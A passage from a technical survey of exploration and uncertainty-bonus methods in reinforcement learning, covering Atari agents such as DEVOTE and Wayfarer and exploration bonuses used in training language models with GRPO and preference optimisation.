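$$u(s,a)=\nu(s,a)+\sum_{s',a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\,u(s',a'),$$

where $\bar P$ is the average transition probability under the posterior and $\nu$ is the local uncertainty about the reward and the next state. (With discounting, $\gamma^2$ multiplies the sum.) On the path of 25 steps, each $\nu$ is 0.01 and $u$ at the start is 0.25. The agent takes the square root only after adding everything up, and gets 0.5.

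They prove that $u$ is at least as large as the posterior variance of the policy's Q-value, assuming bounded average rewards and no repeated visits to a state within an episode. The bound can be loose when the agent does not know where actions lead. For example, in a 25-step game with average rewards between −1 and 1, if the agent has tried an action with two possible next states 100 times, their simplest formula allows a local variance of 12.5 for that action alone, a standard deviation of about 3.5. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) derives a tighter equation whose solution is the posterior variance itself. This equation subtracts the variation in the next state's value that would remain even if the agent knew the transition probabilities.

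Both equations describe the uncertainty about one policy. If the current policy never turns right at the next junction, uncertainty about the right-hand path has zero weight in $u$, even though the agent might find a much better policy there. White points out that many practical methods share this feature because they act on uncertainty estimates for the current policy. White suggests starting with variance estimates large enough to cover their own errors.

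For Atari, O'Donoghue and colleagues added a second output to DQN, a network that learns Q-values from screen images. The new output estimates $u$. For the local uncertainty, they treat the activations $\phi(s)$ in the last hidden layer as the inputs to a linear regression and use

$$\nu(s,a)\propto\phi(s)^\top\Sigma_a\,\phi(s).$$

The matrix $\Sigma_a$ shrinks in directions that the agent has often seen when taking action $a$. If every state had its own feature, the expression would be $1/n$, where $n$ is the visit count. The agent then adds random noise with standard deviation proportional to $\sqrt u$ to each Q-value and picks the action with the highest result. This is approximate Thompson sampling, so although the agent propagates uncertainty, it does not act on an upper confidence bound. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's assumptions do not hold here.

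The table gives their results on 57 Atari games after 200 million frames, as percentages of an expert human's score.

| Exploration method | Mean score | Median score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN with occasional random actions | 689 | 79 | 21 |
| DQN with a bonus added to each reward | 473 | 77 | 24 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, one-step updates | 776 | 95 | 26 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, 150-step updates | 440 | 126 | 35 |

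One game, Atlantis, strongly affects the means, so the medians are more informative. The agent with the reward bonus used the square root of the same local uncertainty, so it added standard deviations, and its median score was no better than ordinary DQN's. The best results came from passing uncertainty back over 150 steps at a time, which helps distant uncertainty reach early actions quickly.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with one-step updates reached about 500 points in 200 million frames, enough to get the first key and enter the second room. With 150-step updates and slightly more noise, it scored about 3,000 after 500 million frames. These scores were close to the best at the time.

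### K-learning and the value of perfect information

O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, gives an optimistic value function with a more direct link to the value of information. The method, K-learning, has an agent that likes risk, but only the risk that comes from its own ignorance. It values an uncertain quantity $X$ at

$$\tau\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{X/\tau}\big],$$

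where the expectation is over the posterior. The positive number $\tau$, called the temperature, controls how much the agent likes this risk. A smaller $\tau$ means more optimism. For a normal posterior with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula gives $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\tau)$. The bonus is proportional to the variance, so independent steps combine correctly. The 25 steps get a total bonus of $0.25/(2\tau)$, the same as a single step with a standard deviation of 0.5.

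The agent computes these optimistic values, or K-values, backwards from the end of the episode. It replaces the maximum in Bellman's equation with a soft maximum and chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{K(s,a)/\tau}$. O'Donoghue proves that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Q^*(s,a)\big]\le\tau\ln\sum_a e^{K(s,a)/\tau}.$$

The left side of the inequality is the first term in the formula for the value of perfect information for one episode. Subtracting the return the agent can expect with its present knowledge from the right side therefore gives an upper bound on that value. O'Donoghue does not make this connection, but it follows from the inequality.

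For the two arms from the start, the limit is three times the true value of perfect information about arm B, which is 0.040 per round. The right side of the inequality reaches its minimum of 0.620 when $\tau$ is about 0.13, and subtracting arm A's known reward of 0.5 gives a limit of 0.120. At that temperature, B's K-value is 0.55 and A's is 0.50, so the agent pulls B about 60 per cent of the time.

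K-learning bounds the value of learning everything at once, for use in a single episode. The K-value of B does not separate what one pull would reveal, how many rounds could benefit and how much reward the pull gives up. O'Donoghue's schedule lowers the temperature roughly as $1/\sqrt t$, where $t$ is the number of episodes already played, so the bonus is proportional to $\sqrt t/n$. The bonus for a neglected action therefore keeps growing, as in UCB1, even when few episodes remain.

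With this schedule, the average regret over the prior is of order $H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAT}$ up to logarithmic factors, within a factor of $H$ of the known worst-case lower bound. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (2020) also describes K-learning as an approximation to Thompson sampling that replaces random samples with deterministic optimism. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) adapts the method to neural networks that learn a policy without a model of the world. That paper emphasises that rewarding a policy for randomness is not enough, because it encourages only small random deviations rather than long, purposeful sequences of actions.

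### How networks estimate uncertainty

All these methods need a local measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. Pseudo-counts, which O'Donoghue and colleagues credit to work by Bellemare and others in 2016, extend the idea of a visit count to images that never repeat exactly. A model assigns each image a probability $\rho$. After training on the image once more, it assigns the probability $\rho'$. If the model behaved like a table of frequencies, the image's count would be

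$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

If seeing an image once more raises the probability the model assigns to it from 1 to 1.1 per cent, the image's pseudo-count is about 10. A familiar image changes the model less, so its pseudo-count is higher. The agent can then use a bonus such as $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$. *Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) instead uses pseudo-counts as the local uncertainty in the uncertainty Bellman equation.

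Random network distillation needs no probability model. It uses one network with fixed random weights and trains a second to predict the first one's output on the images the agent has seen. The second network's error is small for familiar images and usually larger for new ones, and the agent receives this error as a bonus. The first network's output is meaningless, so the error measures novelty but not how much reward is at stake.

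An ensemble of networks comes closer to measuring uncertainty about value. Each member estimates the Q-values, and the spread of the estimates indicates how uncertain those values are. Networks trained on the same data may agree even where they have no data, so some methods add a different fixed random function, called a random prior, to each member. Training cancels the effect of these functions where there are data, but elsewhere they still make the members disagree. The agent can use an upper limit of the estimates, or it can approximate posterior sampling by picking one member for each episode and following it.

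An ensemble's uncertainty estimates depend on the random functions used as priors. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of ensemble to fit a curve from data in separate clusters. A plain ensemble and one with ordinary random networks as priors became overconfident in the gaps between clusters. The third used random functions built from waves, with a chosen length scale, and its uncertainty grew with distance from the data.

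### An optimistic critic from 2026

Diaz-Bone and colleagues use these wave-based priors in DEVOTE, an algorithm that keeps the estimate of reward separate from the estimate of novelty. For each prior, a second network learns to cancel the random function on the states and actions the agent has tried. The size of what remains is the local novelty $e$. Another network estimates $F$, the discounted novelty that the agent can still reach later. The exploring policy then maximises roughly

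$$Q(s,a)+\beta\,[\,e(s,a)+F(s,a)\,],$$

where $Q$ is the ordinary estimate of long-run reward. Standard Q-learning would treat differences between the random functions at successive states as if they were rewards, and learning $F$ separately avoids this. It also allows $F$ to follow the exploring policy, so novelty on a path that the reward-seeking policy avoids can still count.

The bonus falls as the agent explores, so the best place to explore keeps changing. Networks trained on changing targets can gradually lose their ability to learn. DEVOTE counters this by periodically mixing fresh random weights into the weights of $F$ and the exploring policy.

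Diaz-Bone and colleagues made one design choice that goes against the example of the 25 steps. They passed back the absolute size of each remaining error, so that positive and negative errors could no longer cancel, and found that this improved exploration. If the errors on the 25 steps were independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, their absolute sizes would average 0.08 and add up to 2.0, while the absolute size of the total error would average only 0.4. Diaz-Bone and colleagues made their comparison in tasks without rewards, where the aim was to visit as many different states as possible. An agent in such a task loses nothing by overestimating novelty, and two errors that would cancel in the total still mark two places it has not visited.

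DEVOTE also divides the estimated reward by its typical range and sets $\beta$ to 1 in every task. This makes tuning easier, but the bonus is then not measured in units of reward. If all the rewards in a game were ten times larger, the value of information would be too, and DEVOTE would usually weigh reward against novelty much as before. But if the stakes changed in one part of the game, the novelty there would not change.

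The tests compared DEVOTE with random network distillation, an ensemble version of Thompson sampling, an optimistic method that learns a model of the world, and a standard agent that explores by taking random actions. Each result is an average over five runs. In Deep Sea with 50 rows and no reward, DEVOTE matched the best competitor within 500,000 steps. It visited more states than any other method in a spiral maze and in a task with a simulated running robot.

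Random network distillation beat the standard agent in Deep Sea and on the running robot but failed in the maze. Thompson sampling did well in the maze but helped little in the other two tasks. So Osband and Van Roy's results for small worlds do not simply carry over to deep networks. An agent that stores its values in a table can sample from its actual posterior, but a handful of networks may represent that posterior badly.

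DEVOTE also earned the most reward in two harder tasks, each with 40 million steps. In one, a four-legged robot had to get around a wall although its reward encouraged it to head straight for the goal. In the other, a robot arm earned rewards for lifting an object but got no guidance on where to put it. Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose the length scale of the random functions separately for each task, based on how well the agent explored, which gave DEVOTE some advantage.

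### The noisy television

A well-known weakness of novelty bonuses is that they can keep rewarding an agent for watching random events. Suppose a television shows one of 1,000 pictures at random at each step. An agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict the next picture could watch forever, because even a perfect model would give each picture a probability of 1 in 1,000, so its log loss would stay at $\ln1{,}000$, or about 6.9. If the pictures have no effect on the agent's rewards, the value of information from watching them is zero from the start.

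Prediction error does not distinguish what the agent has yet to learn from what nobody could predict. Random network distillation avoids one form of this problem because its target depends only on the current image and a network could in principle learn it exactly. But a television showing random static produces a new image at every step, and each may earn a bonus.

One remedy is to reward improvement in the predictions instead of their error. If the loss on the television falls from 8.0 to 6.9 and then stops falling, the bonus disappears. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) uses this approach and reports that it handles random disturbances in Atari games well. Its agent made some progress in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million. Learning progress, like information gain, can come from something irrelevant. If some pictures were more common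 than others, the agent would receive a bonus for learning their frequencies.

Another remedy is to ignore changes that the agent does not control. Lintunen and Machado describe a similar trap in which an agent is rewarded, whatever it does, for slow changes such as a countdown or passing traffic. Their agent trains a network to compare two images some steps apart and infer which action the agent took. Traffic does not help identify the action, so the network tends to leave it out of its description of the situation. Without this training, scores across ten games were lower.

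Control is also an imperfect guide to what matters. An agent with a remote control can change what is on the television. The timing of a moving obstacle may matter a great deal even though the agent cannot affect it. For this reason, Lintunen and Machado let the part of their agent that chooses actions see the whole screen.

O'Donoghue and colleagues hoped that the last layer of a Q-network would filter out irrelevant changes, since the network learns features that help to predict reward. Using such features is closer to the value of information, which also depends on reward. But the network needs rewards to learn which features matter, and an agent in Montezuma's Revenge must explore before it finds any reward.

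### Where the benchmarks stand

By 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 had exceeded the standard human score on all 57 Atari games, using many copies of each game running in parallel. Lintunen and Machado tested their agent, Wayfarer, in the harder setting where it learns from a single copy. They used ten games where exploration is difficult or rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them. After 200 million frames, Wayfarer's median score was 0.69 and its mean was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human reference. It did better overall than two established agents that also learn from one copy, and about as well as DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and collects data from several copies.

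Wayfarer outscored the other agents in the comparison on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but none of the agents exceeded the human reference in either game. Lintunen and Machado know of no agent learning from a single copy that has scored above zero in Pitfall!, another of the ten games.

Wayfarer learns skills that carry it between distant parts of the game, such as moving right and down a ladder, and can choose a skill as if it were a single action. It does not use an uncertainty bonus of the kind described above. One skill in Private Eye led all the way to the gun after 6 per cent of the training. With half the training, the full agent's median score was 2.5 times that of a version without skills, although its mean score was only 1.2 times that version's. Part of the benefit of a propagated bonus therefore seems to come from long, coherent sequences of actions, which can help even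 without an estimate of what the agent would learn.

Deep Sea has become less demanding as a test of uncertainty estimates. Each square usually has its own input to the network, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues note that almost any random prior then gives a useful novelty signal. Deep Sea still tests whether an agent can carry a bonus back over 50 steps, but not whether it can recognise that two different images show the same situation.

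Comparing scores in Montezuma's Revenge also requires care, because some methods have more information than others. *TopoExplore* (2026), a search method, reads the level, room, keys and position directly from the game's memory, so it does not have to infer from the screen whether it has reached somewhere new.

The game also has a bug, which *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) documents. If the explorer jumps from a certain rope onto a skull's platform while carrying a key, the key disappears and the player receives a reward. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so an agent can repeat this indefinitely and raise its score without exploring further.

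## Exploration bonuses in the training of language models

To teach a language model to reason, developers have it write several solutions to each problem, check the final answers automatically and adjust the model to make correct solutions more likely. Developers use these solutions only to improve the model, so the task resembles sampling before one final choice more than a bandit problem. Several recent methods nevertheless add a bonus modelled on upper confidence bounds.

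### How training narrows the range of answers

A common training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of solutions to each question. Solution $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. Its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)},$$

and training makes solutions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight solutions are correct, their advantages are 1.73 and those of the other six are −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Since only the final answer earns a reward, the model has to stumble on a whole chain of correct reasoning before it can start to learn, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out.

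Researchers measure the results by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ solutions is correct. Training can raise pass@1 but lower pass@k for large $k$. Suppose a model solves one question with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.02, and training changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.001. Average pass@1 rises from 0.16 to 0.45, but average pass@256 falls from 0.997 to 0.61.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found this narrowing on the training questions too. They compared the solutions a model wrote during training with an equal number from the untrained model. The model in training solved new questions faster at first but eventually fell behind. It also gave fewer distinct answers to questions it had not yet solved, although those questions had given it nothing to learn from. Its concentration on a few answers had spread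 from the questions it had solved.

### Counting final answers

Two long solutions are almost never identical, so counting whole texts would give every solution the same bonus. Song and colleagues count final answers instead, of which the untrained models gave fewer than 50 per question on average. If the model has given answer $a$ to question $x$ a total of $N(x,a)$ times, the bonus is

$$b(x,a)=\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\Big\}.$$

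They multiply this by 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the model, and add it to the advantage. They leave the final answer out of the update to keep the model from earning bonuses by attaching unusual answers to the same reasoning.

With this bonus, models solved more of the training questions but did not reliably do better on new ones. Song and colleagues explain that a bonus of $1/\sqrt N$ suits noisy rewards, whereas a checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Once the checker has rejected an answer, checking it again has no value, yet after four tries the bonus is still 0.5. They suspect that repeating wrong answers makes the model worse at other questions. The bonus also changes the weights of the finished model, whereas a bandit player can ignore it when making a final choice.

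The improved version, UCB-Con, subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a bonus the first three times it appears, nothing the fourth time, and a penalty after that. On the easier of the two training sets the constant was 1, so the term was never positive and only discouraged repetition. Another version, Batch, penalises an answer in proportion to how many other solutions in the group share it, regardless of how often it appeared in the past.

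The table shows the average results on four sets of competition problems after training on 3,840 questions from the harder set. The models are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, and each figure is a percentage averaged over three runs.

| Method | Llama, pass@1 | Llama, pass@32 | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 19.6 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 58.0 |
| Plain count bonus | 20.8 | 38.8 | 39.2 | 58.0 |
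| UCB-Con | 24.2 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 58.9 |
| Batch | 22.7 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 59.4 |

Part of the benefit comes from preventing performance from declining late in training. Without a bonus, Llama's best pass@32 during training was 47.4, higher than the best of 44.8 with UCB-Con, but its best pass@1 was lower, at 21.8 compared with 24.3.

Song and colleagues justify their bonus with a regret bound and make no claim about the value of information. Their model has $K$ possible solutions but only $m$ possible answers. Regret can still grow in proportion to $K$ in the worst case. If seeing one solution lets the learner recognise every other solution with the same answer, regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order $\sqrt{mT\log T}$. But this regret counts wrong answers during training, which waste only computing time.

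Finding more correct answers during training may also do little to improve the finished model's performance on new problems. In another test, Song and colleagues trained Llama on 996 questions that it had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. The bonuses helped it solve more of these questions, but no method of training on them meaningfully improved its performance on new problems.

### Comparing internal representations

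Counting answers works only when there are few possible answers. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, instead compare solutions through the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes a text. They average these over a solution and compress the result into a shorter vector $h_i$. With $k$ solutions in the group, solution $i$ has the reward

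$$r_i+\beta\,h_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}h_i,\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{j=1}^{k}h_jh_j^\top,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\lambda$ is a small constant for numerical stability and $\beta$ is 0.01. Suppose seven of eight vectors point in one direction and the eighth at right angles to it. If all have length 1 and $\lambda=1$, the bonus before multiplying by $\beta$ is 1/8 for each of the seven and 1/2 for the eighth.

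When $\Sigma$ is built from past data, the same expression is the uncertainty measure that O'Donoghue and colleagues used in Atari games, and its square root is proportional to the margin in a confidence bound. Tuyls and colleagues rebuild $\Sigma$ for every batch, so their bonus measures how much a solution differs from the others in its group, not how uncertain the model is after all its attempts.

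They also switch the bonus off when every solution in the group is wrong, because the bonus made results worse in that case. One likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so when the rewards are otherwise equal, even tiny differences in the bonus become full-sized advantages. In the example above, the unusual solution would have an advantage of 2.6 however small $\beta$ was. Switching the bonus off avoids this, but also removes it from the questions where a new approach could be most valuable.

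Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of maths problems. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, pass@80 with the bonus matched pass@256 with plain GRPO. For large $k$, plain GRPO did worse than the untrained model, while GRPO with the bonus did as well or better. For small $k$, the bonus slightly reduced accuracy. They used the same 30 problems to choose which version of the model to test, which makes the AIME result less certain.

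The measure can also help choose which outputs to check when checking is expensive. The value of a check is then the probability that it finds the first success. If similar outputs tend to fail together, an output unlike those that have failed may be the better choice, even if it looked less promising at first. In a test with protein sequences, Tuyls and colleagues chose from 2,048 candidates per prompt and used computer predictions in place of laboratory work. Finding a plausible protein took an average of 240 checks with random selection and 6.7 with selection for diversity. The method did not help when they made the language model's sampling much more random. They suspect the reason is that incoherent texts look novel but are rarely correct, the same weakness that novelty bonuses have in video games.

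*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that a simpler novelty bonus did not help. The agent answered questions by retrieving documents, and received an extra reward of 0.1 when no other attempt in the batch had retrieved the same set. After training with this bonus, it could solve four new problems in one difficult category but could no longer solve three others. Training on correctness alone produced a larger gain. The untrained model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem, so the bonus had little to add.

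### Optimism in preference training

For many tasks there is no automatic checker. People or other models compare two responses, and training fits the language model to their preferences. The usual assumption is that the chance of preferring one response depends on the difference in reward between the two. Training aims for a high reward, minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best model $\pi$ for this objective satisfies

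$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+V(x),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $V(x)$ is the highest value the objective can reach for that prompt. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses this identity to train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that repeatedly sampling from the model and retraining it with DPO can fail when $\beta$ is small. Their example has only two responses, and the reference model rarely gives the better one. With a probability that does not shrink as $\beta$ does, every model stays well below the optimum for at least $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is about 260 rounds for $\beta=0.02$ and 134,000 for $\beta=0.01$.

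Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the loss that DPO minimises:

$$\alpha\sum_i\ln\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i),$$

where each $\tilde y_i$ is a response from the reference model and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. The term pushes down the probability of these responses. According to the identity, if the reward of a response stays the same, a lower probability implies a higher $V(x)$. With $\beta=0.1$, halving the probability raises the implied value by 0.07. Among models that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO therefore favours one that implies a higher achievable reward. Probability moves from typical responses to others that might be better.

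Xie and colleagues prove that the best model found in $T$ rounds falls short of the optimum by at most order $\sqrt{C/T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $C$ depends on how varied the possible models' responses are and on the size of the rewards. They derive this guarantee about the final model by bounding the average shortfall over all rounds, which is cumulative regret divided by $T$. The proof does not estimate how much any particular comparison would improve the model.

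Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3 for DPO without the exploration bonus, and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 24.9. They warn that repeating a training run with a different random seed can change these scores by 3 or 4 points, which is more than XPO's lead on either benchmark.

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a flaw in the theory behind two similar methods. Both methods favor preference models that imply a high achievable value. But adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt raises that value without changing any preference, so the bonus has no effect on which responses the language model gives. The formulas these methods use in practice, such as XPO's, avoid the problem.

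Li and colleagues propose a family of bonuses that includes these formulas. They use a response's probability under the reference model to measure how little the model has explored it. This takes little compute, but a response that was rare at the start still counts as rare after many trials.

In experiments with a Mistral model, the three versions of the method won 79.7 to 81.0 per cent of comparisons against the starting model, while DPO won 78.4 per cent and XPO 79.7 per cent. The gains were larger after training on maths problems that the reference model had failed to solve in two attempts. Pass@16 on AIME 2025 was then 28 to 29 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for DPO.

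*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a bonus that is closer to a confidence bound. The bonus is proportional to the square root of an expression like that of Tuyls and colleagues, but it applies to pairs of responses and uses a matrix built from all past comparisons. If differences in reward are linear in the model's representations, the bonus with the theoretical constant is an upper limit on the error in the estimated difference between two rewards.

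Optimism may be unnecessary if $\beta$ is large. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) argues for sampling from the current best estimate with no bonus. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best model for the objective gives every response at least $e^{-1/\beta}$ times its probability under the reference model. This factor is 0.37 for $\beta=1$, so ordinary sampling keeps trying most responses. For $\beta=0.1$ it is 0.00005, and a good response whose estimated reward is wrongly low may never be sampled again.

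### Training for many attempts

Song and colleagues point out that variety has two uses. It can uncover correct answers during training, and it helps anyone who samples many solutions from the finished model and keeps the best. In the second case variety is part of the goal, so a penalty for repetition need not approximate the value of information.

One can also train for pass@k directly, an approach that *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) reviews alongside exploration bonuses. If a model solves a question with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, and a small increase in $p$ raises pass@k by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much. With $k=8$, this factor is 5.6 for $p=0.05$ and 0.06 for $p=0.5$. The objective therefore directs training towards hard questions without a bonus for uncertainty.

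### Estimating what a sample is worth

Some recent methods do estimate the value of another sample, usually to decide how many solutions to request for each question. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) keeps a posterior over the model's success probability $P$ on each question. The value of $n$ further samples is the chance that at least one is correct,

$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-P)^n\big].$$

With a uniform prior, the first three samples for a new question add 0.50, 0.17 and 0.08. For a question with eight failures so far, they add 0.10, 0.08 and 0.07. The best way to divide four samples is three for the new question and one for the other. Because each sample for a question adds less than the one before, always choosing the sample that adds most is optimal for this measure.

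A correct solution teaches the model little if it already solves the question nearly every time. *Knapsack RL* (2025) therefore multiplies two quantities. One is the chance that a group of $n$ solutions contains both right and wrong answers, without which GRPO learns nothing:

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n.$$

The other estimates how much the model would learn from such a group, which is greatest when $p$ is about 1/3. A single sample has no value under this measure, just as the knowledge gradient is zero when one result cannot change a choice. Four samples give an 81 per cent chance of a useful group when $p=0.35$, but 64 samples give only a 73 per cent chance when $p=0.02$.

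*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) comes closer to the full calculation. It treats the counts of successes and failures on all questions as the state and works backwards from the last sample, as one can for a small bandit problem. If $\hat p$ is the estimated success probability on a question, a sample for that question is worth

$$\hat p\,V(\text{one more success})+(1-\hat p)\,V(\text{one more failure}).$$

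This includes the benefit of using each result to direct later samples. As with bandits, the exact calculation soon becomes too large. The values also cover only a single batch, so they leave out the update's effect on later training.

Choosing the right comparisons could save more with human feedback, because it is expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats this choice as a problem of experimental design. A comparison gives more information about the reward model when the two responses differ more and the outcome is less certain. But two bad responses can be very different and evenly matched, and learning which one people prefer may reveal a lot about the reward model without changing what the language model should write.

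*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) tested several ways of choosing which pairs of responses to compare. One method picked the pair expected to reveal the most information. Another, double Thompson sampling, drew plausible reward models at random and chose responses that were best under them. Double Thompson sampling did better, which suggests that concentrating on responses that might be best helps. Neither method used an optimistic bonus, so the test does not directly compare optimism with seeking information.

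*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports a much larger saving with a method that uses information to choose responses. After fewer than 20,000 human choices, the method matched a standard one trained on 200,000. But the standard method collected all its data in advance, and the new one also changed how the model learned from each choice, so the comparison does not show how much of the saving came from exploration.
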